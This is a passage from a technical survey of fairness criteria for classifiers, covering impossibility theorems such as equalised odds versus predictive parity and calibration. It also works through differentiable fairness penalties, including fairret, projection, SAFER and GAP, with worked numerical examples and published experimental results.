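Gupta and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They claim in Theorem 1 that equalised odds and equal accuracy can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the model "engages in random prediction". They correctly derive that the accuracies match when TPR + FPR = 1, but they mistakenly call this random prediction. A model guesses at random when TPR = FPR, or equivalently when FPR + FNR = 1. The model in the table above meets the condition they derived, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, and it is right nine times out of ten. Both conditions hold only when TPR and FPR are both 0.5, as in a coin toss.

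Theorem 2 concerns a measure called FPNED, which adds up each group's distance from the overall FPR and FNR. Gupta and colleagues claim that a model can have zero FPNED and equal accuracy only if the base rates are equal. But FPNED is zero exactly when equalised odds holds, so this theorem should allow the same exceptions as Theorem 1. The proof loses one of them because its last step drops the factors 1 − FNR and 1 − FPR. The equation that remains has the same quantity on both sides, the size of group A times the size of group B, so it is true for any base rates. For the lender, each side is 200 × 200 = 40,000. With $P$ and $N$ for the numbers of positives and negatives in each group, keeping the factors gives the condition

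$$(\text{TPR}-\text{TNR})(P_A N_B - P_B N_A) = 0,$$

which holds when the base rates are equal or when TPR = TNR.

The paper's example of a model with an accuracy of 0.77 in both groups is almost a counterexample. TPR + FPR is 0.77 + 0.23 = 1.00 in group A and 0.75 + 0.23 = 0.98 in group B, at or close to the value of 1 for which the identity gives equal accuracy. A slightly less accurate model would meet both criteria exactly. With 75 true positives and 25 false positives in group A, and 15 and 45 in group B, both groups have a TPR of 0.75, an FPR of 0.25 and an accuracy of 0.75.

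Gupta and colleagues are right that equalised odds does not guarantee equal accuracy, and the gap can be large when TPR + FPR is far from 1. They also object that equalised odds harms groups with low base rates, but those groups get lower accuracy only when TPR + FPR is above 1. If the lender had a TPR of 0.40 and an FPR of 0.02 in both groups, its accuracy would be 0.69 in group A and 0.92 in group B, which has the lower base rate. TPR + FPR is also below 1 in the paper's own results. On its larger dataset, the proposed model has an average TPR of 0.68 and an average balanced accuracy of 0.82, which implies an average FPR of about 0.04. A model with those rates in every group would be more accurate for the groups that fewer posts are about.

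The experiments also use a different measure from the theorems, balanced accuracy instead of ordinary accuracy. Balanced accuracy depends only on the TPR and the FPR, so equalised odds always implies equal balanced accuracy. The converse is false, because a higher TPR in one group can offset a higher FPR. When a competing loss does worse for rarely targeted groups, Gupta and colleagues describe the result as aligned with their proof, but a proof about ordinary accuracy cannot explain a difference in balanced accuracy.

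### Predictive parity and calibration

Predictive parity conflicts with equalised odds much more seriously. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the precision identity in a form that shows why:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot\text{TPR}.$$

If two groups have the same precision and the same TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. The only exceptions are extreme cases, such as an FPR of zero in both groups. Every acceptance is then correct, so precision is 1 in both groups, even if the model misses many positives. To achieve this, a lender would have to approve only people who are certain to repay.

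The formula helped explain a dispute over COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica found that the tool rated black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both sides' figures were consistent. In those records, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, a tool with a precision of 0.60 and a TPR of 0.60 in both groups would have an FPR of 0.42 for black defendants and 0.26 for white defendants.

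Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They ask for calibration within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are actual positives. They also ask that the average score of actual positives, $y$, be the same in both groups, and likewise the average score of actual negatives, $x$. These averages play the part of the TPR and the FPR. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

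$$(1-\pi)\,x + \pi\,y = \pi, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,(1-y).$$

For the lender, this means $x = 1-y$ in group A and $x = (1-y)/9$ in group B. Both equations hold only if $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the equations would be identical, and the lender could meet all the conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score.

Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity, as Chouldechova points out. Suppose everyone the lender accepts has a score of 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, 90% of the acceptances are right in the first group and 60% in the second.

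Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, studied base rate tracking, a weaker requirement than calibration. It allows a group's average score to differ from its base rate, as long as the difference is the same in every group. In the notation above, this difference is $x - \pi(x+1-y)$. If the groups share $x$ and $y$ but have different base rates, the differences are equal only when $x+1-y = 0$, which again means perfect prediction. Using ratios instead of differences does not remove the conflict with equalised odds.

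Stewart and colleagues also warn that authors use "equalised odds" for two different conditions on scores. The weaker one requires groups to have equal average scores among actual positives and among actual negatives, while the stricter one requires the same distribution of scores. They also mention that Reich and Vijaykumar avoid the conflict by requiring calibration of the score but equal error rates only for the decisions. A clinic could, for instance, show doctors a calibrated risk and use a separate rule, designed to equalise error rates, to decide whom to invite for a test.

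### The maximal compatible sets

Most of this research has looked for combinations that fail. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie (2025) instead worked out which combinations are possible among seven criteria: demographic parity, equal TPR (equal opportunity), equal FPR, predictive parity, false omission parity, equal accuracy and treatment equality. They count a combination as possible if, for a range of unequal base rates, the entries in the confusion tables can still vary over some range.

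All 21 pairs of the seven criteria can hold together, but only five of the 35 sets of three can, and no set of four can. This leaves 12 maximal sets, which are sets that can hold together but no longer can if a developer adds any other criterion.

| Maximal sets of three | Maximal sets of two |
|---|---|
| Equal TPR, equal FPR, equal accuracy | Demographic parity, equal accuracy |
| Predictive parity, false omission parity, equal accuracy | Treatment equality, equal accuracy |
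| Equal TPR, equal FPR, demographic parity | Demographic parity, predictive parity |
| Equal TPR, predictive parity, treatment equality | Demographic parity, false omission parity |
| Equal FPR, false omission parity, treatment equality | Demographic parity, treatment equality |
| | Equal TPR, false omission parity |
| | Equal FPR, predictive parity |

Four of the 12 sets include equal accuracy. One of them combines it with equal TPR and equal FPR, which together make up equalised odds, so this result also contradicts the 2026 theorems.

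A model can satisfy equal accuracy, predictive parity and false omission parity together when the same percentage of its acceptances and rejections are correct. Its accuracy then equals that percentage. This condition is hard to meet when positives are rare. If 80% of acceptances and 80% of rejections were correct, 20% of rejected applicants would be actual positives, so no group could have a base rate below 0.20. The lender, whose group B has a base rate of 0.10, would need more than 90% of both acceptances and rejections to be correct.

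With demographic parity, accuracy can be at most one minus half the difference in base rates, which is 0.80 for the lender. To reach 0.80, the lender would accept 60 applicants in each group, turning away 40 in group A who would repay and accepting 40 in group B who would default.

Treatment equality imposes no ceiling, but it can hold despite a large difference in TPR. Suppose the lender makes 10 false negatives and 20 false positives in each group. Its accuracy is 0.85 in both groups, but it rejects 10 of the 100 people who would repay in group A and 10 of the 20 in group B.

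When base rates differ, the selection-rate identity shows that only a model with uninformative predictions can satisfy demographic parity, equal TPR and equal FPR together. Defrance and De Bie acknowledge this but include the combination because their definition does not require predictions to be informative. They also say that their results apply to fairness penalties. If a combination of criteria is impossible, the penalties for those criteria conflict because they cannot all reach zero.

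### Approximate satisfaction

These results concern exact equality, which few developers need. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the model must approach perfect prediction or the groups' base rates must approach each other as the permitted deviations shrink towards zero. That leaves open how much freedom a developer has with a tolerance of, say, five percentage points.

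Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that there is often plenty. They worked out which combinations of FPR and FNR remain possible when the groups' error rates and accuracies may differ slightly. If all of these differences may be at most $\tau$, the relation they start from implies that in each group

$$|\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}| \le \frac{2\tau}{|\pi_A-\pi_B|}.$$

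With a tolerance of 0.05 and the lender's base rates, the FPR and the FNR can be up to 0.25 apart. The original lender's FPR of 0.30 and FNR of 0.20 are well within that limit, and its accuracy gap of 0.04 is within the tolerance. When base rates differ by only 0.10, the limit rises to 1 and rules out almost nothing. Bell and colleagues cite the gap in US high school graduation rates between white students and Black and Brown students as a real example of a difference that size.

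Precision is more sensitive to base rates. Bell and colleagues report, from their analysis and experiments with five datasets, that many models nearly equalise FPR, FNR and precision when base rates differ moderately. They also found that more models do this when there are fewer places to fill. At the COMPAS base rates of 51% and 39%, a model with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.30 in both groups would have precisions of 0.71 and 0.60. Letting the TPRs and the FPRs each differ by five points, in the direction that narrows the precision gap, would cut it from 11 points to just under 6. The same allowance would cut the lender's precision gap only from 50 points to 45.

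*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) presents a post-processing method for finding a compromise among demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. The method searches for the adjustment that best satisfies all three while allowing small violations. In the paper's experiments, it improved the three criteria together with little loss of performance.

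A model that meets every criterion on a developer's list may still be unfair in some other way. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness, and that requiring enough criteria to do so leads back to the classical impossibility results. Approximate fairness is still possible, because features can keep some of their predictive value when a developer removes only part of the group information from them.

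## Penalties built from soft error rates

Once developers have chosen a criterion, they need a version of it that gradient descent can follow. The simplest approach is to leave out the threshold. Instead of counting the actual positives who score above 0.5, a soft TPR averages their scores:

$$\text{soft TPR}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i} s_i,$$

where the sum runs over the $n_g$ actual positives in group $g$. An applicant who scores 0.62 now counts as 0.62 of an acceptance, and the soft TPR goes up if the score rises to 0.63. In the same way, the soft FPR is the average score of the actual negatives, the soft selection rate is the average score of the whole group, and soft accuracy is the average probability that the model gives to the true label.

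A soft rate is the average rate a lender would get if it accepted each applicant at random, with probability equal to the applicant's score. Buyl and colleagues define their classifiers this way. If a lender uses a threshold instead, the soft rate only approximates its actual rate.

### Equal opportunity by hand

Suppose three applicants in each group would repay. Those in group A score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and those in group B score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The soft TPRs are 0.70 and 0.50, and the squared difference gives the penalty:

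$$D = (0.70 - 0.50)^2 = 0.04.$$

Raising one score in group A raises that group's soft TPR by a third as much. The gradient of the penalty is therefore 2 × 0.20 × 1/3 = 0.133 for each score in group A and −0.133 for each score in group B. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers the scores in group A and raises those in group B.

The model produces each score by passing an unbounded number, the logit $z$, through the sigmoid $s = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of the sigmoid is $s(1-s)$, and multiplying the gradient on the score by this slope gives the gradient on the logit.

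| Group | Score | Gradient on score | Slope $s(1-s)$ | Gradient on logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.133 | 0.09 | 0.012 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.133 | 0.16 | 0.021 |
| A | 0.4 | 0.133 | 0.24 | 0.032 |
| B | 0.7 | −0.133 | 0.21 | −0.028 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.133 | 0.24 | −0.032 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.133 | 0.16 | −0.021 |

The scores closest to 0.5 move most, which here are the 0.4 in group A and the 0.6 in group B. If the logits could move independently, one step of size 10 would bring the soft TPRs to 0.66 and 0.56 and cut the penalty from 0.04 to about 0.011. In a real model the scores depend on shared parameters, so moving one also moves others.

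The penalty pushes down the scores of people in group A who would repay, while the ordinary loss pushes them up. If the loss is the average cross-entropy over these six applicants, its gradient on each logit is $(s-1)/6$. The penalty outweighs the loss for an applicant in group A once λ exceeds $1.25/s$, which is 1.39 for the score of 0.9, 1.56 for 0.8 and 3.13 for 0.4. With λ above 3.13, the first step would lower the scores of all three creditworthy applicants in group A, even though a threshold of 0.5 already accepts two of the three in each group.

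### Equalised odds as two penalties

Equalised odds needs a second term for the FPR:

$$D = (\text{TPR}_A-\text{TPR}_B)^2 + (\text{FPR}_A-\text{FPR}_B)^2.$$

Suppose three other applicants in each group would default, with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in group A and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in group B. The soft FPRs are 0.30 and 0.20, so the second term is 0.01 and the total penalty is 0.05. Each applicant affects only one of the terms. If one type of error does more harm, developers can weight the terms differently, as *MIFair* does in its equalised odds penalty.

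The penalty should square the TPR gap and the FPR gap separately. A penalty on the difference between the two gaps would be zero if both rates were 0.20 higher in group A than in group B. The groups would then have equal balanced accuracy but very unequal odds.

Parikh and colleagues used absolute differences instead of squares in their segmentation experiments. In the example with three positives per group, the gradient of an absolute difference is 1/3 per score whatever the size of the gap. The gradient of the squared version is 0.133 when the gap is 0.20 but only 0.013 when the gap is 0.02. Squares therefore tend to leave a small gap, because the ordinary loss can easily offset such a weak gradient. The gradient of an absolute difference does not shrink before the gap closes, but it can then make the gap alternate between positive and negative.

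### The fairret framework

Developers could derive a separate penalty for every criterion, but most of the work would be repetition. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie presented a general method, fairret, at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2024, together with a library for PyTorch, a common toolkit for training neural networks. The user picks a statistic and a way of penalising differences in it, and the library calculates the penalty alongside the ordinary loss. The statistic for group $g$ has the form

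$$\gamma(g) = \frac{\sum_{i \in g} (\alpha_0 + \beta_0 s_i)}{\sum_{i \in g} (\alpha_1 + \beta_1 s_i)}.$$

The four coefficients can depend on a person's features and true label $Y$, but not on the person's group or score. The table gives the coefficients for each criterion.

| Criterion | $\alpha_0$ | $\beta_0$ | $\alpha_1$ | $\beta_1$ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Linear |
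| Equal opportunity | 0 | $Y$ | $Y$ | 0 | Linear |
| Equal FPR | 0 | $1-Y$ | $1-Y$ | 0 | Linear |
| Equal accuracy | $1-Y$ | $2Y-1$ | 1 | 0 | Linear |
| Predictive parity | 0 | $Y$ | 0 | 1 | Linear-fractional |
| False omission parity | $Y$ | $-Y$ | 1 | $-1$ | Linear-fractional |
| Treatment equality | $Y$ | $-Y$ | 0 | $1-Y$ | Linear-fractional |

For equal opportunity, the numerator is the sum of the actual positives' scores and the denominator is the number of actual positives, so the ratio is the soft TPR. For predictive parity, the numerator is the same but the denominator is the sum of all scores in the group. A criterion is linear if $\beta_1$ is zero for everyone. The framework also covers conditional demographic parity, a linear criterion that compares selection rates only among people who share some legitimate characteristic. Equalised odds has no row of its own because it combines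 equal opportunity with equal FPR.

In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) write the statistics in terms of each group's TPR and FPR instead of individual scores. They classify the criteria the same way, but their table does not include treatment equality.

The type of statistic affects the gradient. The gradient of the soft TPR on an actual positive's score is always one divided by the number of actual positives. The gradient of soft precision on a score is

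$$\frac{Y_i - \text{precision}}{\sum_{j \in g} s_j},$$

which changes as the model changes. For the lender's group B, treating its 70 acceptances as the sum of the scores, the gradient is 0.011 for someone who would repay and −0.003 for someone who would default. If the model halved every score in the group, precision would stay the same but both gradients would double. A penalty on precision can therefore become erratic for a group that the model rarely accepts.

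### The Norm and SmoothMax penalties

The simplest penalties in the library start from the normalised violation, which compares each group's statistic with the overall statistic $\bar\gamma$ for everyone:

$$v_g = \left|\frac{\gamma(g)}{\bar\gamma} - 1\right|.$$

In the worked example, the overall soft TPR is 0.60, so the violation is 0.70/0.60 − 1 = 0.167 for group A and also 0.167 for group B. Dividing by the overall statistic prevents the model from reducing the penalty by scaling down all its scores. Halving all six scores would reduce the squared gap from 0.04 to 0.01, even though the groups would be just as unequal in relative terms. The normalised violations would stay at 0.167.

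The Norm penalty combines the violations into a single number by taking the length of the vector they form, which is 0.236 here if the developer uses the ordinary Euclidean length. SmoothMax is meant to focus on the group with the largest violation. For $m$ groups it is

$$\log \sum_{g} e^{v_g} - \log m.$$

For violations of a realistic size, SmoothMax is closer to an average than to the maximum, although Buyl and colleagues describe it as a smooth approximation of the maximum. With violations of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, SmoothMax is 0.22, while the maximum is 0.5 and the average is 0.2. The worst group receives 44% of the weight in the gradient, compared with 33% under a plain average. To concentrate on the worst group, a developer would have to multiply the violations by a large constant first.

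### The projection penalty

Norm and SmoothMax give all the actual positives in a group the same gradient on the score, just as the squared penalty does. The projection penalty instead works out a fair target score for each person. At each training step, the computer does two things:

1. It holds the model's scores fixed, calculates the overall statistic, and finds the closest set of scores that gives every group that same value.
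2. It holds these target scores fixed and penalises the distance between them and the model's scores.

The library offers three measures of distance. The main one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a target $t$ and a score $s$ is

$$t\log\frac{t}{s} + (1-t)\log\frac{1-t}{1-s}.$$

Its gradient on the logit is $s - t$. The cross-entropy loss has the gradient $s - y$, so the target works like a second label. For the six applicants who would repay, the targets must average 0.60 in both groups:

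| Group | Score $s$ | Target $t$ | Gradient on logit, $s - t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.835 | 0.065 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.692 | 0.108 |
| A | 0.4 | 0.273 | 0.127 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.794 | −0.094 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.713 | −0.113 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.293 | −0.093 |

The projection subtracts 0.58 from every logit in group A and adds 0.50 to every logit in group B. Compared with the squared penalty, it puts relatively more pressure on the high scores in group A and the low score in group B. With squared distance, the projection would subtract 0.1 from each score in group A and add 0.1 to each score in group B, which can push scores near 0 or 1 outside that range.

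Finding the targets is itself an optimisation problem, but it doesn't have to be solved exactly. In one test with demographic parity, Buyl and colleagues found that ten iterations were enough, and the final violation was slightly lower than with more iterations.

Linear-fractional criteria need an extra trick, because the condition that two ratios be equal is not linear in the scores. It becomes linear if the common value is known in advance. For example, the requirement that a group's precision equal $c$ can be written as

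$$\sum_{i \in g} s_i\,(Y_i - c) = 0.$$

The projection penalty sets $c$ to the current model's overall precision and updates it during training. Buyl and colleagues have no proof that this converges.

### Results on four datasets

Buyl and colleagues tested the penalties on four datasets, each with at least two sensitive attributes.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Records | Share of positives | Sensitive attributes |
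|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Customer takes out a long-term deposit | 41,108 | 11% | Age, marital status |
| CreditCard | Client defaults next month | 30,000 | 18% | Sex, education, marital status, age |
| LawSchool | Applicant gains admission | 65,535 | 25% | Race, sex |
| ACSIncome | Person earns over $50,000 | 195,665 | 41% | Age, marital status, sex, race |

The model was a neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 32 units, and it did not receive the sensitive attributes as inputs. The researchers trained it separately for each combination of criterion, penalty and penalty weight, repeating each with ten random seeds and different data splits, although they mention only five in an appendix on the error estimates. The baselines were a network with no penalty and three existing methods: the prejudice remover of Kamishima and colleagues, a penalty called HSIC that measures statistical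 dependence, and adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to predict the sensitive attribute and penalises the first when those predictions are accurate.

For demographic parity and equal opportunity, both SmoothMax and the KL projection greatly reduced violations with little loss of AUROC (the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative). The projection did better than SmoothMax. Both did better than the three existing methods, but the comparison was uneven because those methods could handle only one attribute and could not target a specific criterion. When the researchers reran the test with a single attribute, their penalties still did better, including on demographic parity, the criterion closest to what the existing methods target.

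None of the methods worked well for predictive parity or treatment equality. SmoothMax never made the violation worse, but its improvements were small and inconsistent. The KL projection usually made both the violation and the AUROC worse. In a shorter version of the paper, the researchers conclude that the best penalty depends on the criterion and the dataset.

Overfitting explains part of the failure. On CreditCard, for example, SmoothMax reduced violations of both criteria much more on the training data than on the test data. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) describes this as a general problem, in which a neural network satisfies a fairness criterion on its training data but not on new data. How well fairness carries over to new data depends on both the data and the method.

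Jiang and Dobriban did come close to predictive parity by post-processing, using a similar trick. They fix a common value for precision, require each group's precision to lie within a tolerance of it, solve the resulting linear problem, and repeat this for a range of values. On COMPAS and ACSIncome, their method approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together, while changing few decisions and losing close to the minimum possible accuracy. It searches over only a few rates per group, whereas a penalty has to adjust thousands of network parameters. However, the method needs each person's group as an input when it makes a decision.

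### More than two groups

With more than two groups, developers have to decide which differences to penalise. The fairret penalties compare every group with the overall statistic. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) tests a penalty that adds up the squared differences between all pairs of groups. This requires less computation than it seems to, because for $m$ groups the sum over distinct pairs is

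$$\sum_{g<h}(r_g-r_h)^2 = m\sum_g (r_g-\bar r)^2,$$

where $r_g$ is the group's rate and $\bar r$ is the plain average of the groups' rates. That penalty uses average logits instead of average probabilities, which gives extreme scores a lot of influence. Moving one person from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the average as much as moving another from 0.50 to 0.91.

A penalty can also compare each group with a reference group. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) gives each of these comparisons its own weight, so developers can weight the most important gaps more heavily. In its TPR version, a correct positive decision lowers the penalty in the other groups but raises it in the reference group. Because the penalty is a signed difference, it keeps falling even after the TPRs are equal, and weights that are too high would reverse the disparity.

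### Overlapping attributes

A model can treat women and men equally, and Black and white people equally, but still treat Black women differently from white women. Buyl and colleagues illustrate this with four people, whose scores could be arranged like this:

| | Black | White | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Man | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A demographic parity penalty for each attribute would be zero here, although two of the four people score less than half as much as the others. (The paper's explanation misidentifies one of the low scorers, but this doesn't affect the point.) Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, call this problem by its established name, fairness gerrymandering. They also point out that if the selection rate is the same in every combination of attributes, it is also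 the same for each attribute separately.

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, measured how much the definition of the groups affects the size of a fairness violation. They trained a model on census records of more than a million people to predict who has public health insurance, without using any fairness method. They then calculated the largest normalised violation in three ways. They compared an advantaged group with a disadvantaged one (the binary format), checked sex, age and race separately (parallel), and checked every combination of the three (intersectional).

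| | Binary | Parallel | Intersectional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.046 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.021 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

One model's selection rate for some combination of sex, age and race was 48% away from the average, yet an auditor using the binary format would have found almost no disparity. The KL projection reduced the intersectional violation of demographic parity to below 0.20 without lowering AUROC. Both the penalty and this measurement used soft rates. Methods designed for hard decisions did much worse on the same test.

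Lee and colleagues found a similar effect in the COMPAS data. When they penalised only the difference between Caucasian and non-Caucasian defendants, that gap shrank, but gaps remained between women and men and among the non-Caucasian groups.

Developers can cover the combinations by treating each one as its own group and applying any of the penalties above. Mondal, Ansari and Das (2025), in *APFEx*, do this with a smooth function in place of the threshold, and they criticise earlier methods for adding up a separate penalty for each attribute. Defrance and colleagues had trained with intersectional penalties a year earlier, although Mondal, Ansari and Das describe their framework as the first to model intersectional fairness explicitly in this way. *MIFair* applies a single penalty to eight combinations of sex, race and relationship status in the Adult census data. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness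 Regularizer* (2025) tests its penalty on four combinations of sex and race, and reports smaller gaps between the highest and lowest groups than with the methods used for comparison.

The number of groups multiplies when attributes are combined. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) gives the example of three genders and three types of employment, which make nine groups. Adding five age bands would make 45. Some of these groups will contain very few people, and even fewer with positive labels. *MIFair* got weaker results for equal opportunity than for demographic parity, especially for non-white groups, because positive labels are scarce in the Adult data. A penalty weight of about 0.16 brought every gap in selection rates below 0.20, but doing the same for true positive rates took a weight of about 13.

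### Continuous attributes

The fairret statistic can handle age, which has no natural groups, by weighting each person's contribution by age instead of by group membership. For demographic parity, this compares the age-weighted average score with the ordinary average. The two are equal when score and age have zero covariance, so the penalty detects only linear relationships. For example, if people aged 20, 40 and 60 score 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, both averages are 0.6 and the penalty is zero, even though the model disadvantages the 40-year-old.

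Lee and colleagues avoid this problem with distance covariance, a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships. It can combine continuous and categorical attributes in one penalty, so it covers groups such as older women without dividing people into age bands. But it targets only demographic parity, and its computation grows with the square of the number of people.

### Groups too small to measure

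If a group has five actual positives and a TPR of 0.70, the standard error of the TPR is about 0.20. A gap of 20 points between that group and everyone else could easily be chance, but an ordinary penalty still pushes the model to close it. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) argues that this reduces accuracy to correct disparities that do not exist. In one of its tests, the Adult data had 228 groups, averaging just under five positives each.

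The paper addresses this with a penalty called SAFER, which compares each group with everyone else. SAFER estimates how large a gap chance could produce, set at 1.96 standard errors, and mainly penalises the part of the gap above that level. For a group with five positives, the level is about 0.40, so a gap of 0.20 incurs almost no penalty. For a group with 500 positives, the level is about 0.04, so the penalty applies mainly to the other 0.16 of the same gap. SAFER treats the level as a constant during each update, because the model could otherwise lower the penalty by making its predictions noisier. A small extra term also penalises gaps below the level. For equalised odds, SAFER adds a second penalty for the false positive rate.

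The researchers compared SAFER with the squared soft-rate penalty from the worked example, averaged over groups, and with two versions of fairret's Norm penalty. They measured unfairness as the part of each TPR gap that chance could not explain. The table shows the lowest cross-entropy loss on test data that each method achieved while cutting unfairness by at least half.

| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit | Taiwan Credit | ACS Coverage |
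|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 0.383 | 0.625 | 0.535 | 0.448 | 0.520 |
| Squared soft-rate penalty | 0.411 | 0.634 | 0.536 | 0.453 | 0.522 |
| Norm, version 1 | 0.427 | 0.656 | 0.541 | 0.467 | 0.524 |
| Norm, version 2 | 0.462 | 0.637 | 0.541 | 0.462 | 0.531 |

SAFER had the lowest loss on all five datasets, but its lead over the squared penalty was large only on Adult and was within the margin of error on German Credit. The comparison also favours SAFER because it uses the measure of unfairness that SAFER was designed to reduce. Part of SAFER's advantage comes from a separate feature, a steep sigmoid centred on the threshold, which replaces the raw scores and tracks actual decisions more closely.

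The clearest evidence for ignoring small gaps comes from the German Credit dataset, where almost none of the disparities were statistically significant. At a penalty weight of 20, SAFER kept the loss at about 0.53, the same as with no penalty. When the researchers removed the allowance for chance, the loss rose to 0.69, the same as for a model that gives everyone a score of 0.5. But a real disparity in a small group may also fall within that allowance, and SAFER then does little to correct it.

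## Equal accuracy and penalties on group losses

Equal accuracy is a linear criterion, so developers can penalise violations of it as they do for equal opportunity, by squaring the difference between the groups' soft accuracies. Several recent methods instead compare the groups' average cross-entropies, which ordinary training already calculates. Both approaches start from $q_i$, the probability the model gives to the true label of person $i$. For a score of 0.8, $q_i$ is 0.8 for an actual positive and 0.2 for an actual negative.

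| Group statistic | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of people with $q_i > 0.5$ |
| Soft accuracy | Average of $q_i$ |
| Cross-entropy | Average of $-\log q_i$ |

The two stand-ins are sensitive to different people. The next table shows how fast each changes as training moves one person's logit towards the true label.

| Probability of the true label, $q$ | Change in cross-entropy, $1-q$ | Change in soft accuracy, $q(1-q)$ |
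|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A soft-accuracy penalty acts mainly on people near the threshold, whose decisions can easily change, and has almost no effect on those the model gets badly wrong. A cross-entropy penalty responds most to confident mistakes. In a group of 100 people, one person with a $q$ of 0.001 adds 0.07 to the average cross-entropy but lowers accuracy by only one percentage point.

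### The GAP loss

Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, proposed a penalty called Group Accuracy Parity (GAP). For two groups with average losses $L_A$ and $L_B$, it is

$$(L_A - L_B)^2.$$

The losses are cross-entropies with class weights that give the rarer label the same total weight as the more common one, so each loss corresponds to balanced accuracy. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2026 paper on detecting which groups a post is about, and write that the loss would correspond to standard accuracy without the weights.

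The 2026 paper extends GAP to many groups by adding up the squared differences between all pairs:

$$\sum_j L_j + \lambda \sum_{j<k} (L_j - L_k)^2.$$

Gupta and colleagues argue that computers can process the pairs in parallel, and that comparing each group with the average could hide a difference between two small groups. But by the identity in the previous section, the sum over pairs for $m$ groups is $m$ times the sum of squared deviations from the average, so comparing pairs detects no difference that squared deviations would miss.

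The identity also shows how much each group counts during training. The gradient of the total multiplies the gradient of group $j$'s loss by

$$1 + 2\lambda m\,(L_j - \bar L),$$

where $\bar L$ is the average of the group losses. Gupta and colleagues settled on a λ of 0.4 for both of their datasets. With seven groups, a group whose loss is 0.10 above the average then counts 1.56 times as much as it would without the penalty. A group whose loss is more than 0.18 below the average gets a negative weight, so training tries to make its predictions worse.

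### Equal losses with unequal accuracies

In 2025, Gupta and colleagues claimed that GAP has a "one-to-one correspondence" with the difference in accuracy, so that minimising one also minimises the other. They concede in the same paper that cross-entropy and accuracy do not strictly correspond, and a small example shows that GAP and the accuracy gap do not either. Suppose the model gives the true label a probability of 0.6 for everyone in group A, but 0.9 for half the people in group B and 0.4 for the other half.

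| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Soft accuracy | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 50% |

The two groups have the same cross-entropy because 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6 × 0.6. GAP and its gradient are therefore both zero, even though the model is wrong about half of group B. Class weights don't change this if positives and negatives have the same mix of probabilities, and the balanced accuracies are then also 100% and 50%.

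Soft accuracy also does badly here. The gap between the groups is only five points and in the wrong direction, so penalising it would push group B's probabilities down and group A's up.

GAP can also penalise a model that already has equal accuracy. If every $q$ is 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B, the model classifies everyone correctly, but the group losses are 0.105 and 0.511, so GAP is 0.16. GAP has no upper limit because cross-entropy has none, although Gupta and colleagues state that GAP always lies between 0 and 1.

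The case for loss gaps is stronger when the losses are small. *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting* (2024) defends them as reasonable proxies for violations of equalised odds and demographic parity, citing earlier experiments and adding a theoretical argument for equalised odds. It uses unweighted cross-entropy, computed separately for each combination of true label and group. For equal accuracy, a simple bound shows when a loss gap is informative. Every wrong decision gives the true label a probability of at most 0.5, and so has a loss of at least 0.693. If both groups have the same unweighted loss $L$, neither can have an error rate above $L/0.693$, so the accuracy gap cannot exceed that either. At a loss of 0.01, the gap is at most 1.4 percentage points. At 0.10 it can be 14 points, and at 0.35, a typical loss for a simple model of the Adult census data, it can be 50.

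### Earlier differentiable versions

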